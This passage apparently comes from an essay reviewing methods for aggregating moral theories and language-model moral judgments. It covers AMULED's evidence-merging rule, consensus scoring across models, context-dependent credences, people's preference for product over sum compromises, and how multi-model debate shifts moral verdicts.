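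The problem of units remains when language models supply the moral judgments, because each model tends to use the scoring scale differently. In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several models score 42,501 everyday dilemmas from 0 to 1 under each of five theories. GPT-4o-mini's scores averaged 0.66 when the models collectively judged the conduct acceptable and 0.42 when they judged it unacceptable. GPT-3.5's averages were 0.55 and 0.27. A score of 0.5 is therefore slightly unfavourable from GPT-4o-mini but slightly favourable from GPT-3.5.

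### Five theories, one reward

Dubey and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to reward an agent that had already learned its main task. Their system, AMULED, works as follows:

1. A program describes the agent's situation in words and prompts the language model five times. Each prompt assigns full credence to one kind of ethics: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care or social justice.
2. Each time, the model divides a total belief of 1 among the available actions.
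3. The program measures how far each theory's beliefs are from the other theories' beliefs, on average. The greater the distance, the lower the theory's weight. Theories with evenly spread beliefs get some extra weight.
4. The program takes the weighted average of the beliefs and combines it with itself four times using Dempster's rule, a method for merging evidence. Here this means raising each average to the fifth power and rescaling the results to add up to 1.
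5. Each action's result becomes its reward. A penalty keeps the agent close to its original policy.

Suppose four theories put 0.8 on action A and 0.2 on action B, and the fifth does the reverse. The fifth theory's average distance from the other theories is four times that of each of the others, so its weight is 6% instead of 20%. The weighted average is 0.76 for A and 0.24 for B, and raising these to the fifth power and renormalizing gives 0.997 and 0.003.

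AMULED normalizes narrowly, because the beliefs for each theory add up to the same total in every decision. Unlike Sen's alternative to the zero-one rule, it does not require the worst option to score 0, so the gap between options can still vary. A theory with beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5 favours neither action, while one with beliefs of 1 and 0 strongly favours one of them. A theory's influence therefore depends partly on how confident the model is about what the theory recommends, which is different from how much is at stake. A utilitarian can be as certain that causing a pinprick is wrong as that causing a million deaths is wrong.

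A model's confidence may also be misleading. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave people and language models dilemmas about which patient should receive a kidney. The models expressed indecision far less often than people did, even though they could choose to flip a coin.

The merging rule comes from engineering, where several sensors monitor the same machine and a reading that disagrees with the rest is probably faulty. But a moral theory that disagrees with the others may be the correct one. Reducing its weight for disagreeing is incompatible with equal say, and it makes the result depend on how the designer lists the theories. In the example, listing the dissenting theory twice raises its total weight from 6% to 20%, because the two copies agree with each other.

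Dubey and colleagues tested AMULED on two tasks. In the first, a robot crosses a room to fetch milk and should pass crying babies, which calms them, without waking sleeping ones. The trained agent did this almost perfectly, but it did not always find an ideal path, and a handwritten reward worked better. The language model sometimes recommended walking through a sleeping baby to get closer to the milk, even when it had labelled this as wrong and another move would have brought the robot just as close.

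In the second task, a car has to avoid collisions and can rescue grandmothers trapped in traffic. A handwritten reward led to many rescues but also excessive collisions and lane changes. An agent trained on simulated human feedback rescued about 10 grandmothers per episode and had about 4 collisions. AMULED rescued more than that without losing too much driving skill. Its merging rule also did better on most of the moral goals than a majority vote, a plain average or taking the highest belief in each action.

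These results show that AMULED can teach goals most of the theories share. The researchers chose the goals in advance, so the tests do not show how well the method handles real conflicts between theories. The researchers recommend it only for routine, low-stakes tasks.

### Several models, one theory

Giving less weight to outliers makes more sense when several models judge what the same theory implies, because then at least some of their disagreement is error. Yuan and colleagues merge scores this way, separately for each theory. They estimate a consensus, measure how consistently each model's scores separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct according to that consensus, and use these measurements to improve the estimate, repeating the process until the numbers stabilize.

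To test the rule, the researchers added a fake model that scored every dilemma 0 or 1 at random. Under a plain average, the fake model agreed with the merged result more closely than any real model did. Its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5, while the real models' scores typically varied by only 0.13 to 0.16 around their averages for acceptable or unacceptable conduct. The model with the widest spread had the most influence, as happens with moral theories when an agent adds them up without normalizing them. Variance normalization would have reduced the fake model's influence to that of a real one. The researchers' rule reduced it further, leaving the real models' agreement with the consensus almost unchanged, because it also accounts for whether a model's scores carry information.

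Yuan and colleagues do not combine the five theories. A designer who did so by standardizing the scores and adding them up would give theories that largely duplicate each other more influence together, as happens with near-duplicate rewards in language-model training. In the study's data, the merged scores for justice and virtue had a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.55 for deontology and utilitarianism.

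Another option is to train a model to represent a theory better. *MoralReason* (2025) did this with GRPO on a dataset built from 680 ambiguous dilemmas. It rewarded both decisions and reasoning that followed a named theory.

### Credences that depend on the context

Szabo and Modgil give a different reason for changing a theory's weight: the agent may be unable to apply it reliably. Besides the hospital robot's lack of time and computing power, they consider uncertainty about distant effects, rules that fail in situations their authors did not foresee, and new options that make a heroic act no longer seem required.

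Their method uses a reliability between 0 and 1 for each theory and action. Suppose the robot starts with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology. Its utilitarian forecast for the room with the insulin has a reliability of 0.1, and all other reliabilities are 1. Multiplying credence by reliability gives 0.06 and 0.40 for that room, which rescale to 13% and 87%. A more cautious version takes the smaller of credence and reliability, which gives 0.10 and 0.40, or 20% and 80% after rescaling. The credences for the patient's room stay at 60% and 40%.

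Their theorem about the weak Pareto principle applies when two things are true:

- The rule is responsive: if one theory scores A higher than another theory scores B, some set of credences makes the agent prefer A.
- The adjustment is flexible: some context can produce any set of credences for each action.

MEC is responsive, and both ways of adjusting credences are flexible, so in some contexts the agent will go against a ranking that all its theories agree on.

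In their example, the robot divides its credence between act utilitarianism, which always calculates consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates otherwise. Calculations have a reliability of 0.1, while the rule "save lives wherever possible" has a reliability of 1 and covers only the patient's room:

| | Insulin: credence | Insulin: score | Patient: credence | Patient: score |
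|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 60% | 1 | 13% | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 40% | 4 | 87% | 3 |
| Weighted sum | | 2.20 | | 2.61 |

Both theories favour the insulin, but the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to graduate admissions at Berkeley, where, by their account, every department admitted women at a higher rate than men. Overall, the university admitted men at a higher rate, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

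The comparison is weaker than it looks because admission rates share a unit and can sensibly be averaged across departments, while scores from different moral theories may not share one. The unreliable forecasts about the insulin also don't affect the result, because both theories' credences for that room are multiplied by 0.1 and then rescaled to 100%, which restores the original 60% and 40%. The patient's room wins because its credence shifts to the theory that uses higher numbers.

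Rescaling each theory from 0 to 1 over the two rooms would prevent this, since the insulin would score 1 on both theories and the patient 0. But the problem can return if a third option widens each theory's range of scores. Suppose the insulin then scores 0.1 on act utilitarianism and 1 on two-level utilitarianism, while the patient scores 0 and 0.9. With the credences in the table, the patient wins again, by 0.78 to 0.46. A designer can avoid the violation by applying any contextual change in a theory's credence to all options.

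A language model could help find the right credences through conversation. Szabo and Modgil imagine an assistant that plans a holiday for a user called Sally. It points out that one destination has the better-value hotels she usually prefers, and she replies that sustainability matters more this time. *MET* (2026) goes further and prompts the model to select a way of handling moral uncertainty from a list that includes following one theory, maximizing expected value and avoiding the worst harm. The expected-value option specifies no common scale, so the model would also have to supply the exchange rate between theories.

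### Do people prefer the sum or the product?

Designers could also choose a rule by finding out which compromises people consider fair. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared adding up utilities with multiplying them, as the Nash bargaining solution does. American adults chose the "best compromise" among three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. In one example, the proposals reduce the cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

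| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal 1 | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Proposal 2 | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Proposal 3 | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours proposal 2 and the product favours proposal 3. When the two rules disagreed, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. With a chart in which area represented the sum, 76% matched the product and 12% matched the sum, although the chart might be expected to favour the sum. People also preferred the product to a sum with a penalty for inequality, and to choosing whatever was best for the worst-off group.

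The study did not test normalized sums. In this example, range normalization gives proposals 2 and 3 the same total, and variance normalization narrowly favours proposal 2. The study also did not test moral theories. All the groups measured their gains in the same unit, so difficulty comparing gains does not explain why people rejected the sum. They may have wanted to be fair to each group, but Sepielli objected that nobody can be unfair to a theory.

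A 2023 version of GPT-4 favoured the product rule even more strongly than people did. But when both rules recommended the same proposal, GPT-4 chose it no more often than chance in three of the four test conditions, while people chose it more often than chance in all four. GPT-4 did better on scenarios with more varied numbers, while smaller models were close to chance. The models are now old, and GPT-4's answers on the easier cases, where both rules agreed, cast doubt on whether it was following the product rule.

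The choice between the sum and the product may rarely matter in practice. Moore and colleagues found that, in existing datasets, the two disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases about everyday moral choices and in 89 of 12,600 cases about self-driving cars.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems approximate the agreements people would reach. Simulating a negotiation takes more computing power than following a rule, so their agent picks the method with the highest expected Nash product minus a penalty for using it. Subtracting the penalty makes the choice depend on the units of utility, which maximizing the Nash product alone avoids. For example, if simulating a negotiation raises the product from 20 to 24 but adds 5 to the penalty, the agent follows the rule instead. If one party's utilities are written in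 units a tenth of the size, the product rises from 200 to 240 for the same penalty, so the agent simulates the negotiation.

### Debating models are not a moral parliament

Developers might hope that a group of language models could act as a moral parliament. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models each rate moral dilemmas from 1 to 7, where a high rating meant that breaking a moral norm for the greater good was acceptable. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed each dilemma for six rounds and rated it.

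Across all dilemmas, discussion raised the odds of a rating above any given level by 36%. The odds rose by 81% in dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing a person to save five others, and did not change significantly when the harm was indirect. The shift appeared in every model, though for GPT-4.1 it was significant only in groups of three.

Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. The models varied more. GPT-4.1 became more likely to break a rule when the benefits were large, while Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some actions with worse outcomes.

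The discussion itself changed the judgment, whereas averaging identical sets of scores would have left the scores unchanged. The shift cannot be a compromise between theories, because no copy represented a theory that the others rejected. Unlike the delegates in Newberry and Ord's parliament, the copies had no credence-based seats, no votes to trade and no imagined lottery, and they had to agree on one dilemma at a time.

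Using different models creates another problem, because some can be much readier than others to change their verdicts. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models decide who was to blame in 1,000 disputes from an online forum. When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 0.6% to 3.1% of disputes, depending on its opponent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28% to 41%. But when the models took turns, GPT-4.1 conformed strongly to verdicts it had already seen.

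If each model in a debate represented a moral theory, the theory's influence would depend on which model argued for it and when that model spoke, regardless of the agent's credences. A designer could still use debate to find compromises, but would need a separate rule to choose among them.
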